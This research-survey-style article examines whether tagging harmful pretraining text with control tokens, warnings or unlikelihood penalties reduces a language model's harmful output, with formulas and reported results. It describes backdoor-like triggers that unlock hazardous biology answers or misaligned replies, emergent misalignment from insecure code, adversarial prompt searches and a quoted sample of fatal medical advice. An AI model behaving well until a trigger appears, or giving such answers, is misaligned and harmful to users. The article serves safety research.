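# Does Tagging Harmful Pretraining Text Teach Models to Avoid It or to Imitate It?

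## What does it mean to tag harmful training text?

Tagging harmful training text means marking it instead of removing it from the data a large language model learns from. A developer finds passages that the finished model should not produce, such as insults, instructions for growing a pathogen, or code with security holes, and attaches a tag to each one. The tag can be a special symbol, the web address the text came from, or an ordinary sentence of warning. Developers hope the model will learn about the harmful material without picking up a habit of writing it. It is not obvious that this works, because a language model learns by predicting text, and it still practices predicting a passage that has a tag in front of it.

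### How a model learns from text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Developers can add tokens that don't correspond to any word, and many tags are tokens of this kind. In training, the model receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to give the token that did come next a slightly higher probability, and repeats this step for each token that follows. Next-token prediction does not distinguish text worth copying from any other text in the training data. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that a model trained this way imitates falsehoods, offensive comments, private details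 and buggy code along with the rest of the internet.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest, uses a huge and varied body of text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user types. Midtraining, as Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, still trains the model on predicting the next token but switches to a smaller, selected blend of documents. Researchers use the term loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, while Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, use it for the last part of pretraining. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example conversations and often through reinforcement learning, in which the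 developer rewards good answers.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more. Post-training used far less text, with 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens) followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

### One passage, five treatments

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that contain exchanges like this one. A user reports jaw pain that comes and goes and a heavy left arm, suggests that lifting weights may be the cause, and asks what to do. An AI assistant replies that such soreness is very common in people who work out, and recommends rest, ibuprofen and ice for two or three days before deciding whether to seek medical care. The symptoms may be those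 of a heart attack, so following this advice could be fatal.

The developer can leave the reply in the training data, where the model learns to predict it just as it learns to predict an encyclopaedia, or delete it. Deletion, or filtering, is the most common safety measure in pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that remove or redact sexual content and personal data before pretraining. Minder and colleagues scored a sample of 500 billion tokens for harmfulness, from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and 27.6 billion tokens (5.5%) scored 3 or above.

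A control token is the lightest way to keep the exchange. In conditional training, Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" token before every sentence in their data, and the developer later prompts the trained model with the "good" token. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) inserts a token for potentially unsafe content at random points in harmful passages, enough to fill 5% of their length, and leaves safe text unmarked. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a "safe" or "unsafe" label after every hundred words or so, and ends the document after an "unsafe" label. A label in that position trains the model to judge the passage before it and to stop if that passage is unsafe. It cannot change how the model predicts the passage itself, because a model predicts from left to right.

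With a written warning, the developer surrounds the exchange with ordinary sentences saying that the reply is dangerous and nobody should repeat it. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) did this with vulnerable code, under comments such as "DO NOT USE". *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, halfway between a control token and a written warning, that puts the plain-language label "This is a toxic post" in front of the text. A new control token has no meaning until training gives it one, whereas the model has already met the words of a warning in millions of other places. O'Brien and colleagues combined the two. Their document places the exchange inside a "quarantine" mode, which has its own new token, and closes with a researcher's note explaining that the reply plays down signs of a cardiac emergency.

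Last, the developer can have another model rewrite the exchange, perhaps as a health article on why someone with jaw pain and a heavy arm needs an ambulance and why waiting is dangerous. This is called recontextualisation, and Maini and colleagues produced about 100 billion tokens of it. One of their originals is a bare web page showing a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was. Unlike tagging, rewriting removes the original wording, so the model doesn't learn to predict it.

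At this scale, a classifier scores the text instead of a person, and someone has to choose the threshold for tagging. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) marked hazardous sentences in a collection of biology texts, using a threshold that caught 40.5% of the collection. They warn that marking too broadly tags harmless biology and marking too narrowly misses hazardous sentences.

Experimenters also add tags at different stages of training. Korbak and colleagues tagged text from the start of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues tagged it during midtraining, and Enkhbayar tagged it while fine-tuning a small pretrained model. A result from brief fine-tuning is only indirect evidence about the effect of tags that were present from the start.

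### Why developers keep harmful text

One reason to keep harmful text in training data is that a model trained without examples of abuse or dangerous advice may not recognize them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues mixed posts from 4chan, an unmoderated and often abusive forum, into otherwise clean data. The resulting models grew steadily better at detecting toxic language, but they also wrote more of it when nobody intervened.

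The other reason is that harmful and useful text overlap. A filter that removes the Duluth page removes a piece of history, and the facts used to make a vaccine can often be used to make a weapon. Some research supports deletion, though. Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models can still learn to behave properly on a subject that a filter has removed, and the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) withstood long attempts to train biological-threat knowledge back in.

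### Five kinds of harmful text

"Harmful" covers several quite different things in these experiments, and a result for one kind need not hold for another.

Toxic language is the simplest case. Korbak and colleagues define it as comments rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion, and a classifier can score it sentence by sentence. The harm is in the words themselves, so the problem is largely solved once a model stops writing such sentences.

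With hazardous knowledge, the harm comes from correct answers. Lee and colleagues work on virology and neighbouring fields, where dangerous and legitimate questions share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. An experimenter therefore has to check both that the model withholds dangerous answers and that it still answers closely related legitimate questions.

False statements need a different test, because a model can rarely mention a claim and still believe it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents, including some in which professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The models then used that temperature in practical tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven. Adding a fixed prefix to the start of every invented document made models bring up the false fact less often in unrelated conversation, but they believed it about as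 firmly as they did without the prefix.

Insecure code usually works, but it contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as a database query that lets them insert their own commands. Researchers study it partly because models trained on it also misbehave outside coding, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how models fine-tuned on such code praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained neither. A study of tags on insecure code can therefore measure the security of the code a model writes, its wider behaviour, or both, and a tag may change one without changing the other.

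Accounts of AI systems behaving badly, from science fiction to research papers on deceptive machines, don't harm their readers. The worry is that a model will learn from them how to behave as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues added invented documents of this kind, about 1% of the training data, and their base model chose the misaligned action in 51% of test scenarios resembling the documents, up from 45%. The rate stayed at 40% on a second set of scenarios, for which they had written no documents.

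### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

A model's disposition is what it tends to do by default, and its ability is what it can do when prompted in the right way. Tice and colleagues measured disposition by describing a situation and offering two actions, neither of which took any particular skill to choose. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Lee and colleagues' main model retained an ability that was not apparent from its default behavior. Its accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9% when the special token was absent, but it had learned to give the hazardous answers when the token came directly before the reply.

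Training on tagged text can have one of three outcomes. In the first, avoidance, the model tends to avoid the harmful material even when the prompt contains the tag. In the second, imitation, it produces the material much as if nobody had tagged it. In the third, it behaves well until the tag, or something like it, appears. Whether this third outcome counts as success depends on who controls the tag. Conditional training aims at it more than at avoidance, since the model learns to write both harmful and harmless text and the developer chooses between them.

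For a model trained on the heart-attack exchange, the outcomes would look like this:

| Test | Avoidance | Imitation | Production only under the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the "good" tag | Sound advice | Dangerous advice | Sound advice |
| Prompt with no tag | Sound advice | Dangerous advice | Usually sound, but depends on how training treated untagged text |
| Prompt with the "bad" tag | Sound advice, or criticism of the bad reply | Dangerous advice | Dangerous advice |
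| All three prompts after further training | Little change | Dangerous advice, unless the new training corrected it | Dangerous advice may return without the tag, or stay tied to it |

Experiments measure how often a model behaves a certain way, so a model can fall between two columns. Base models continue text rather than answer requests, so testing them requires a different kind of prompt. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as half-finished passages and recorded how often a model completed them harmfully.

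A model that avoids harmful text and one that produces it only under the bad tag can look identical until someone supplies that tag, and most safety tests never do. A feature of the training data can also act as a tag without anyone intending it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on recipes of which 20% contained a poisonous ingredient, and every poisonous recipe was for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

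A tester can also put the bad tag in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues found that typing their token into the question did not unlock anything, and refusals of hazardous questions even rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. This is probably because training had always placed the token directly before the answer. A tester who tried the token only in the question would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked an ability that the token could unlock when placed before the answer.

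Further training can make a model less safe, or make it look safer than it is. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, models with and without safety measures in pretraining looked about equally safe after post-training. They then trained all of the models on harmless school mathematics problems, and the conventionally pretrained model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which it gives a harmful answer, nearly quadrupled. Dubiński and colleagues took models fine-tuned on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the ordinary tests, but they still behaved badly when the prompt included a cue from the coding data.

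## What does next-token training learn from a tag?

With or without a tag, the model lowers its loss (the error that training reduces) by giving a high probability to whatever token comes next. A model that trains on harmful text behind a "bad" tag therefore gets better at writing harmful text behind that tag. Once training is done, a developer gets the model to avoid such text by putting the "good" tag in front of the prompt.

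### From control codes to reward tokens

The method began as a way to control style. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on 140 gigabytes of text and began every sequence with a control code naming its source. Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a horror story after the code "Horror" and a four-star product review after "Reviews". Many web pages also began with their own address, and users could invent new addresses containing a date or a topic to get matching articles. The codes carried no approval or disapproval, so a code for a conspiracy forum worked the same way as one for Wikipedia.

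Decision Transformer (2021), a reinforcement learning method, used a score as the tag where CTRL used a source. As Korbak and colleagues describe it, the developer trains a model on records of rewards, situations and actions, then prompts it with a high reward to get a matching action. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to language in *Quark*. They sampled text from a trained model, scored it for toxicity, sorted it into five equal groups by score and put a token for the group in front of each sample. They then trained the model on these samples with the ordinary next-token objective, plus a penalty for drifting far from the original model. They repeated the cycle with new text generated using the token for the least toxic group. Korbak and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining, with two tokens instead of five.

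### What the objective rewards

Take a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with a tag $c$ in front. The model's probability for the whole passage is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tag and the tokens so far (written $x_{<i}$):

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Training maximises the logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum with one term per token. In Korbak and colleagues' version the model also has to predict the tag, which adds one more term. For a single tagged passage:

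$$\log p(c, x) = \log p(c) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Suppose the passage is an insult and $c$ is the bad tag. Every term is the log-probability of something that occurs in the document, and training pushes every term up. No term is subtracted, so nothing in the sum makes the insult less likely after the bad tag.

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the next token of an insult currently has probability $p$, a training step raises its score in proportion to $1-p$, so the increase is large when the model considers the token unlikely and shrinks as the model learns to predict it. The step also lowers the probability of competing tokens, which are the alternatives to the insult. Insults end up rare under the good tag only because few of them appear there in the data.

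Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, prove that the best possible model under this objective imitates bad-tagged text as faithfully as good-tagged text. They split the average loss into two parts. One is the uncertainty that remains even when the tag and the preceding text are known, which training cannot remove. The other measures how far the model's predictions are from the real distribution of text under that tag, and it reaches zero only when the two match for every tag. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, likewise describes conditional training as training a model to imitate internet text conditional on its score.

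### Penalising the marked tokens instead

A developer who wants training itself to discourage harmful text needs a different formula. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) adds a penalty to the loss at each position $t$:

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{k \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\bigl(1 - p(k \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty that shrinks as the probability of the tokens in $\mathcal{C}^t$ falls. These are tokens that the model should not choose at that point. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

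Korbak and colleagues adapted this to harmful pretraining text by treating the tokens of each harmful sentence as the ones to avoid. Their objective, which training maximises, is

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{good}} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{bad}} \log\bigl(1 - p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\bigr)$$

Training now lowers a harmful token's score in proportion to $\alpha p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. The penalty is therefore strongest on tokens the model was already likely to write. The text contains no tag, so the penalty doesn't depend on one.

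However, the penalty falls on every token of a marked sentence, including the "you" and "are" of an insult. That may be why Korbak and colleagues' unlikelihood model for toxicity was bad at predicting the last word of ordinary passages. They set $\alpha$ to 1 for toxic text but only 0.01 for Python code that broke a style guide.

### An example with 1,000 documents

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training documents are harmful. A classifier puts the bad tag on 90 of these and, by mistake, on 45 of the 900 clean ones. Everything else gets the good tag.

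| | Harmful | Clean | Total | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad tag | 90 | 45 | 135 | 67% |
| Good tag | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |
| All documents | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A model that matches these data perfectly and is given only a tag will write a harmful document 67% of the time after the bad tag and 1.2% of the time after the good tag. If it starts with no tag and treats the tag as unknown, its rate is the average of these two, weighted by how common each tag is. That average is 10%, the same as the harmful share of the raw data, so tagging has separated the harmful text without making the model less likely to produce it overall.

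The remaining 1.2% consists of the ten harmful documents that the classifier missed. A stricter threshold might catch 99 of the harmful documents while wrongly tagging 200 clean ones. The harmful share under the good tag would then fall to 1 in 701, or 0.14%, but more than a fifth of the clean documents would no longer count as examples of good text. Unlikelihood training with the original classifier would reward the ten documents it missed and penalise the 45 clean ones it wrongly tagged.

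### What an untagged prompt implies

Few prompts are empty, and the words of a prompt are evidence about the kind of text it comes from. Castillo and colleagues treat the prediction of a model that receives no tag as an average over the possible tags. With a good tag and a bad one, the average is

$$p(\text{good} \mid x_{<i})\; p(x_i \mid \text{good}, x_{<i}) \;+\; p(\text{bad} \mid x_{<i})\; p(x_i \mid \text{bad}, x_{<i})$$

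The first factor in each product is the probability of that tag given the text so far, so whoever writes the prompt controls both of these factors. In their illustration, the training data mix Wikipedia and Reddit, and a few Reddit-like sentences are enough to make the model write like Reddit.

In the example, the odds that a random document carries the bad tag are 135 to 865, a probability of 13.5%. Suppose a user types an untagged prompt that is 20 times as likely in bad-tagged text as in good-tagged text. By Bayes' rule, the odds of being in bad-tagged text are multiplied by 20, to 2,700 to 865, a probability of about 76%. If the prompt carries no further information, it raises the chance of a harmful continuation from 10% to about 51%, which is much of the effect that typing the bad tag would have.

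The formula describes how an ordinary language model behaves if it fits its data well, but the model never carries out the calculation as a separate step. Keskar and colleagues did carry it out, using CTRL to rank the sources most likely to have produced a given sentence. They treated every source as equally likely at the start, because the true proportions favoured the largest sources too heavily. Small changes to a sentence could change the ranking. For "Global warming is a lie", a forum for simple explanations ranked first, but adding a full stop moved a forum for unpopular opinions to the top.

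Supplying the good tag means the model doesn't have to infer it, but the rest of the prompt still matters. Suppose a different prompt is 20 times likelier in harmful documents than in clean ones, whichever tag they carry. Among the good-tagged documents, the ten harmful ones the classifier missed now count as much as 200 against 855 clean ones, so the chance of a harmful continuation is 19%, compared with 69% with no tag. The good tag still helps a great deal, but an attacker who finds the right prompt can get the model to imitate the harmful text the classifier missed.

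All of this assumes that the model treats a missing tag as an unknown tag, which depends on how the developer tagged the data. If every training document carried a tag, an untagged prompt is unlike anything in the training data. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged at random, partly to train the model on some untagged text. If only harmful text carries a tag, as in the schemes of Maini and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues, a missing tag is a sign of clean text and works much like a good tag.

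Castillo and colleagues replaced the tag in the text with control signals sent through a separate channel that the prompt cannot write to. The signals set topics, such as mortgages or ecology, and a second AI system wrote prompts meant to override them. The model kept 92% of its original score for staying on topic, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a conventional model given the topic as a written instruction in its prompt, kept 26%. The prompts were not meant to extract harmful text, but the results support the idea that a fixed signal is harder to override than one the model has to infer.

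### Where the tag goes and whether it counts

Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. If a fifty-sentence article contains one insult, tagging the whole article as good teaches the model to treat the insult as good text. Tagging it as bad teaches the model to associate the bad tag with 49 harmless sentences too. Sentence tags avoid both problems. They also give the model examples of good sentences that follow bad ones, so it can learn to follow the latest tag even when that tag conflicts with the earlier text.

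A tag also becomes less useful as the text goes on. Castillo and colleagues prove that the reward for reading a tag equals the information it adds to the preceding text. A tag adds the most information before the first word and almost none after a paragraph of abuse, because the paragraph already shows what kind of document it is. Castillo and colleagues therefore spliced unrelated stretches of text together, which made the tag more useful because the preceding words were less predictive of what came next. In a model of about 400 million weights, splicing made steering 12.2% stronger at the highest setting.

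A tag after the passage trains something else. The probability of a tag and a passage together can be split in two ways:

$$\log p(c) + \log p(x \mid c) \;=\; \log p(x) + \log p(c \mid x)$$

The left side describes a tag placed before the passage, and the right side describes one placed after it. When the tag comes after, the passage contributes $\log p(x)$, the same terms as in untagged pretraining, and the tag only adds separate training in recognising harmful text. A tag in the middle combines both effects, since it can affect only the predictions of tokens after it.

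Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, tested how much marking a token helps when the mark affects only the prediction of later tokens. During training, a model learns to predict each token and then uses it to predict what follows. The researchers replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training set with plausible but wrong words and measured how much worse the trained models became at predicting clean text. Leaving the wrong words out of the loss, so the models weren't trained to predict them, recovered none of the damage. Flagging each wrong word in the input, while still training the models to predict it, recovered 39% in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2, another small model. The flagged models relied less on the wrong words as context. The percentages may not carry over from wrong words to harmful content, but the experiment separates learning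 to predict a token from learning to use it as context.

The developer must also decide whether to include the tag in the loss. If it is included, the model learns to predict the next tag, and after several bad sentences it may well write another bad tag and continue from it. Korbak and colleagues prevented this in their toxicity experiments by setting the probability of both tags to zero during generation. Lee and colleagues left their token out of the loss, so their model never learned to write it. Letting a model choose its own tags would not make it safer in principle. Castillo and colleagues show that a signal the model predicts from the preceding text contains no information beyond that text, so the developer has to supply the good tag.

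### What the idealised account leaves out

The calculations above treat each tag as if it had its own model. But the same weights produce the text under both tags, so a training step on bad-tagged text changes weights that the model also uses under the good tag.

Lee and colleagues' experiments show such an effect. They trained one model to refuse hazardous biology questions, and another to refuse them unless a special token came first, in which case it gave the hazardous answers. On 166 questions from an ordinary virology test, asked without the token, the first model refused 97 and the second only 33. The two behaviours were therefore not independent, because learning the hazardous answers under the token had made the second model better at telling hazardous questions from harmless ones.

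They then varied the share of correct answers in the token-marked training data from 30% to 100%, leaving the refusal examples unchanged. Across 24 runs, models that knew more of the hazardous material under the token also tended to confine their refusals more closely to hazardous questions when the token was absent (a rank correlation of 0.54). The spillover was useful here, but the shared weights could just as easily transfer unwanted behavior from one tag to the other, and we can't predict from the formulas which will happen.

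The formulas also don't cover how long a model takes to learn what a tag means. When Korbak and colleagues added their two tokens to a model that had already had ordinary pretraining, the quality and safety of its output became noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of further training.

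## Does conditional pretraining reduce harmful output?

Conditional pretraining greatly reduces harmful output when the developer puts the good tag in front of the prompt. Korbak and colleagues, who first applied the method to pretraining, measured an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional pretraining, a thirteenfold drop. Every text behind the lower figure began with the good tag, so the figure doesn't measure what the model would write without a tag. Later experiments with a warning tag in a larger model's training data also produced large drops, but the largest came when the developer used the tag again while the model was writing.

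### The first experiment

Korbak and colleagues trained their models from scratch, using the design of the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights. They trained each one on 3.32 billion tokens, about the most efficient amount for that size. They studied three kinds of unwanted text and chose an automatic scorer for each.

For toxicity, the classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. For personal data, a program counted items such as email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers. It also counted the names of people, places and organisations, so an ordinary sentence from a news report could count as a leak. For code style, a checker counted breaches of PEP8, the style guide for Python code. The toxicity and personal-data models trained on 1.95 million documents from the Pile, an open collection of varied text, and the code models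 trained on 1.5 million Python files.

The thresholds for the good token were strict. One detected item of personal data, or one style violation in a line of code, was enough for a bad token. In the toxicity task, a sentence got the good token only if Detoxify estimated its probability of being toxic at 0.056% or less. Only about the safest 5% of sentences passed, so the good token marked unusually clean text, and most of the text with the bad token was ordinary and harmless.

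To test a model, Korbak and colleagues had it write 4,096 short texts without a prompt, ran the same scorer over them and averaged the results. The toxicity score is an average probability, not the share of toxic texts. A model could score 0.0141 by writing a few vicious texts among thousands of clean ones, or thousands of slightly rude ones. The researchers therefore also looked at the worst texts from each model, and conditional training improved those by a similar amount. Scores under conditional training were still falling when training ended, which suggests that more data would have lowered them further.

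The main weakness of the test is that the same classifier, Detoxify, both tagged the training text and scored the model's output. If Detoxify misses a veiled insult, the insult gets a good token in training, and a model that imitates it gets a good score in the test. The thirteenfold drop shows that the model learned Detoxify's standard of toxicity very well, but a human reader might see a smaller improvement. Human ratings would not be fully conclusive either. Korbak points out that in two earlier projects, workers who judged model output agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

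### Four other ways to use the same scores

Korbak and colleagues used the same scores in four competing methods. Filtering dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the remaining ones until the model had seen 3.32 billion tokens. Unlikelihood training, the penalty described in the previous section, lowered the probability of each token in a bad sentence.

The last two methods kept every sentence but gave bad ones less weight. Reward-weighted regression multiplies a sentence's contribution to training by

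$$e^{R/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the reward, here minus the probability that the sentence is toxic, and $\beta$ sets how much the reward matters. A perfectly clean sentence has a weight of 1. With the value they chose for toxicity, $\beta = 1$, a sentence that Detoxify considers certainly toxic still has a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. The model goes on practising toxic sentences at more than a third of full strength, which may be why this method helped so little. Advantage-weighted regression is similar, but it first subtracts the reward that the model expected at that point in the text.

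The researchers also needed a measure of general ability, because a model that writes nonsense is rarely toxic. They took 4,096 texts from GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, and computed

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{model}}(x_i)}$$

This number is small when the model assigns GPT-3's texts about the same probability as GPT-3 does. For code, Codex, a programming model, replaced GPT-3.

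| Method | Unwanted output | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Lowest for toxicity and personal data, second lowest for code style | Close to ordinary pretraining on language, weaker on programming |
| Filtering | Lowest for code style, otherwise close behind | Furthest from GPT-3 or Codex on personal data and code style |
| Unlikelihood training | Much lower for toxicity, slightly lower for the other two | Very poor at predicting the last word of a passage in the toxicity task |
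| Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression | Slightly lower | Clearly further from GPT-3 or Codex than ordinary pretraining |

Filtering came close to conditional training on unwanted output, and there is a simple reason to expect this. Korbak describes the distribution that conditional training aims for as

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \;\propto\; p(x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common a text is on the internet and $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is the chance that the scorer labels it good. With a fixed threshold, that chance is either 1 or 0. The target is then internet text with everything labeled bad removed, just as in a filtered dataset. The conditional model has the advantage of also learning grammar and facts from the text labeled bad.

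Other tests of ability mostly support this account. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the conditional toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the conditional personal-data model averaged 72.5, compared with 72.1 for ordinary pretraining in both cases. These gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. On programming problems, ordinary pretraining did clearly better than conditional training, and only filtering matched it on one of the two measures. Conditional training also produced somewhat less varied output.

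### Tagging from the start or near the end

Scoring and tagging a whole pretraining corpus is more work than tagging a small dataset for fine-tuning, so Korbak and colleagues tested whether tagging only the later part of the data would be enough. They took models trained normally on 50% or 90% of the data and used conditional training for the remaining 1.66 billion or about 300 million tokens, respectively.

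Late tagging helped, but it worked less well than tagging throughout pretraining on all three tasks. For personal data, where lower scores are better, the model with tags throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for tags in the second half and 0.0023 for tags in the last tenth. Late tagging also left the model easier to attack. After one round of adversarial prompting, a late-tagged model leaked as much personal data as the fully tagged model did after ten.

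Korbak and colleagues conclude that learning good behaviour from the start is better than learning bad behaviour and then trying to unlearn it. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, though, because the model with tags throughout was also trained on two to ten times as many tagged tokens as the late-tagged models. Those models also had to learn two new tokens, and the disruption from adding them lasted about 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. A fairer test would train two models on the same number of tagged tokens, introduced early for one and late for the other.

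### Ten rounds of adversarial prompting

A model that writes clean text unprompted may still write abuse if a prompt elicits it. Korbak and colleagues automated the search for such prompts. They began with a pool of prompts, had the model continue each one 512 times and scored the results. They then drew four prompts from the pool, strongly favouring the most effective, and gave them as examples to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, which wrote 20 similar ones. These were added to the pool, and the process repeated for ten rounds. They ran the whole search ten times for each model and task.

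The researchers put the good token before the hostile prompt and prevented the conditional model from producing the bad token. With these safeguards, the model's average score on toxicity and personal data was still up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's after ten rounds. But the scores of all five methods rose from round to round, and none had levelled off by the tenth. The good token made harmful output harder to obtain but did not rule it out, and an attacker who continued past ten rounds would presumably have obtained more.

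Some individual prompts also produced worse results than the averages suggest. On toxicity, the worst prompt for the ordinary model scored 0.96, and the worst for the conditional model scored 0.16. The conditional model did worse on personal data, where a list of made-up email addresses led it to produce 0.058 detected items per character, or about one every 17 characters. The worst prompt for the ordinary model scored 0.036. On code style, the worst prompts scored 0.71 for the conditional model and 0.41 for the ordinary one, though these scores include the style of the prompt itself.

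In the email result, the prompt probably had more influence than the tag. No sentence with a detectable email address followed the good token in training, so the model had almost no examples of a good token followed by five addresses. With a list in the prompt, the easiest continuation is another address.

Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity. The most effective prompt against it scored only 0.008, and it also performed well on a fixed set of difficult prompts not tailored to the model. This fits the training objective, since the unlikelihood penalty, unlike conditional training, doesn't depend on a tag. Unlikelihood training comes closer to teaching avoidance, but it left this model with poor general ability and was the least robust method on personal data.

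### Toxicity tokens in PaLM 2

Google used control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2, its 2023 large language model. Korbak and colleagues describe this as follow-up work that got good results with tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. If a fraction is enough, developers can avoid much of the work of tagging. However, outsiders can't check how well the method worked or copy it. According to *Dolma* (2024), the documentation of an open training corpus, Google found toxic text with Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, but did not state the threshold or whether it scored sentences or whole documents. The description of the control tokens was also too brief for others to reproduce the method.

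In 2025, Maini and colleagues released SafeLM, a well-documented model with 1.7 billion weights, along with much of its training data. SafeLM uses a tag differently.

### A tag that works as an alarm

Maini and colleagues use only a warning token, which they scatter through unsafe passages, and have no token for good text to put in front of a prompt. They tried inserting the warning token at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. A model trained on such data learns to predict the warning token, and the developer can use that prediction to detect harmful text.

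Suppose the model has learned the pattern perfectly. The probability it gives to a warning token in the next position is then roughly

$$p(\text{tag next} \mid \text{text so far}) \;\approx\; 0.05 \times p(\text{unsafe passage} \mid \text{text so far})$$

A value of 0.04 means the model's estimated probability that it is in an unsafe passage is about 80%, and 0.001 means about 2%. The developer can use the language model itself as a harm detector instead of running a separate classifier.

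SafeBeam, the decoding method that Maini and colleagues built on this, is a version of beam search. An ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished continuations of a prompt and extends them in parallel. At each step it tries the likeliest next tokens for each continuation and keeps the most probable results. SafeBeam adds a check before that choice:

1. It extends every unfinished continuation with each of several likely next tokens.
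2. For each result, it looks up the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. It discards the half with the highest probabilities.
4. From the remaining half, it keeps the continuations that the model finds most probable, and repeats the process.

For example, a half-finished passage about breaking into a house might continue with a method for forcing the lock or with advice to call a locksmith. The first continuation should raise the probability of the warning token, so SafeBeam would tend to drop it even if the model assigned it a higher probability than the second. The model can still generate the harmful continuation, and an ordinary decoder might well choose it.

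Unsafe training passages were full of warning tokens, so a long passage without any is itself a sign of safe text. At a rate of 5%, a 100-token stretch of an unsafe passage has less than a 1% chance of containing no warning token. A model that has learned this will give the token a low probability late in any untagged text, harmful or not, so a fixed alarm threshold would fail. SafeBeam avoids this problem by comparing candidates with each other, which only requires the harmful ones to score higher than the others. However, it always discards exactly half of the candidates, so if all of them are harmful, half are still kept.

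### How much the tag does without SafeBeam

Maini and colleagues tested their models after pretraining, after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example requests and answers, here including some refusals), and after further fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics. The attack success rates were:

| Training and decoding | Base model | After instruction tuning | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
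| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining, ordinary decoding | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining, SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

SafeBeam makes a large difference in the base model and after harmless fine-tuning. The table doesn't isolate the tags' effect under ordinary decoding, because "safety pretraining" also includes rewritten harmful text, examples of refusals and moral lessons. In a separate comparison, Maini and colleagues added these changes one at a time, apparently without tags. Their chart ends at 23.0%, the same as the middle row of the table, although their text gives 20.0% for the last step. Either the middle row describes a model without tags, or the tags made no difference until SafeBeam used them. In both cases, the published figures contain no evidence that the warning tag alone makes a model safer under ordinary decoding.

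This also affects the comparison that Maini and colleagues offer as proof that tags belong in pretraining. After harmless fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on the model with tags in pretraining and about 30% of the time on a model trained with the tag only in instruction tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning cannot remove unsafe behaviour that a model learned in pretraining.

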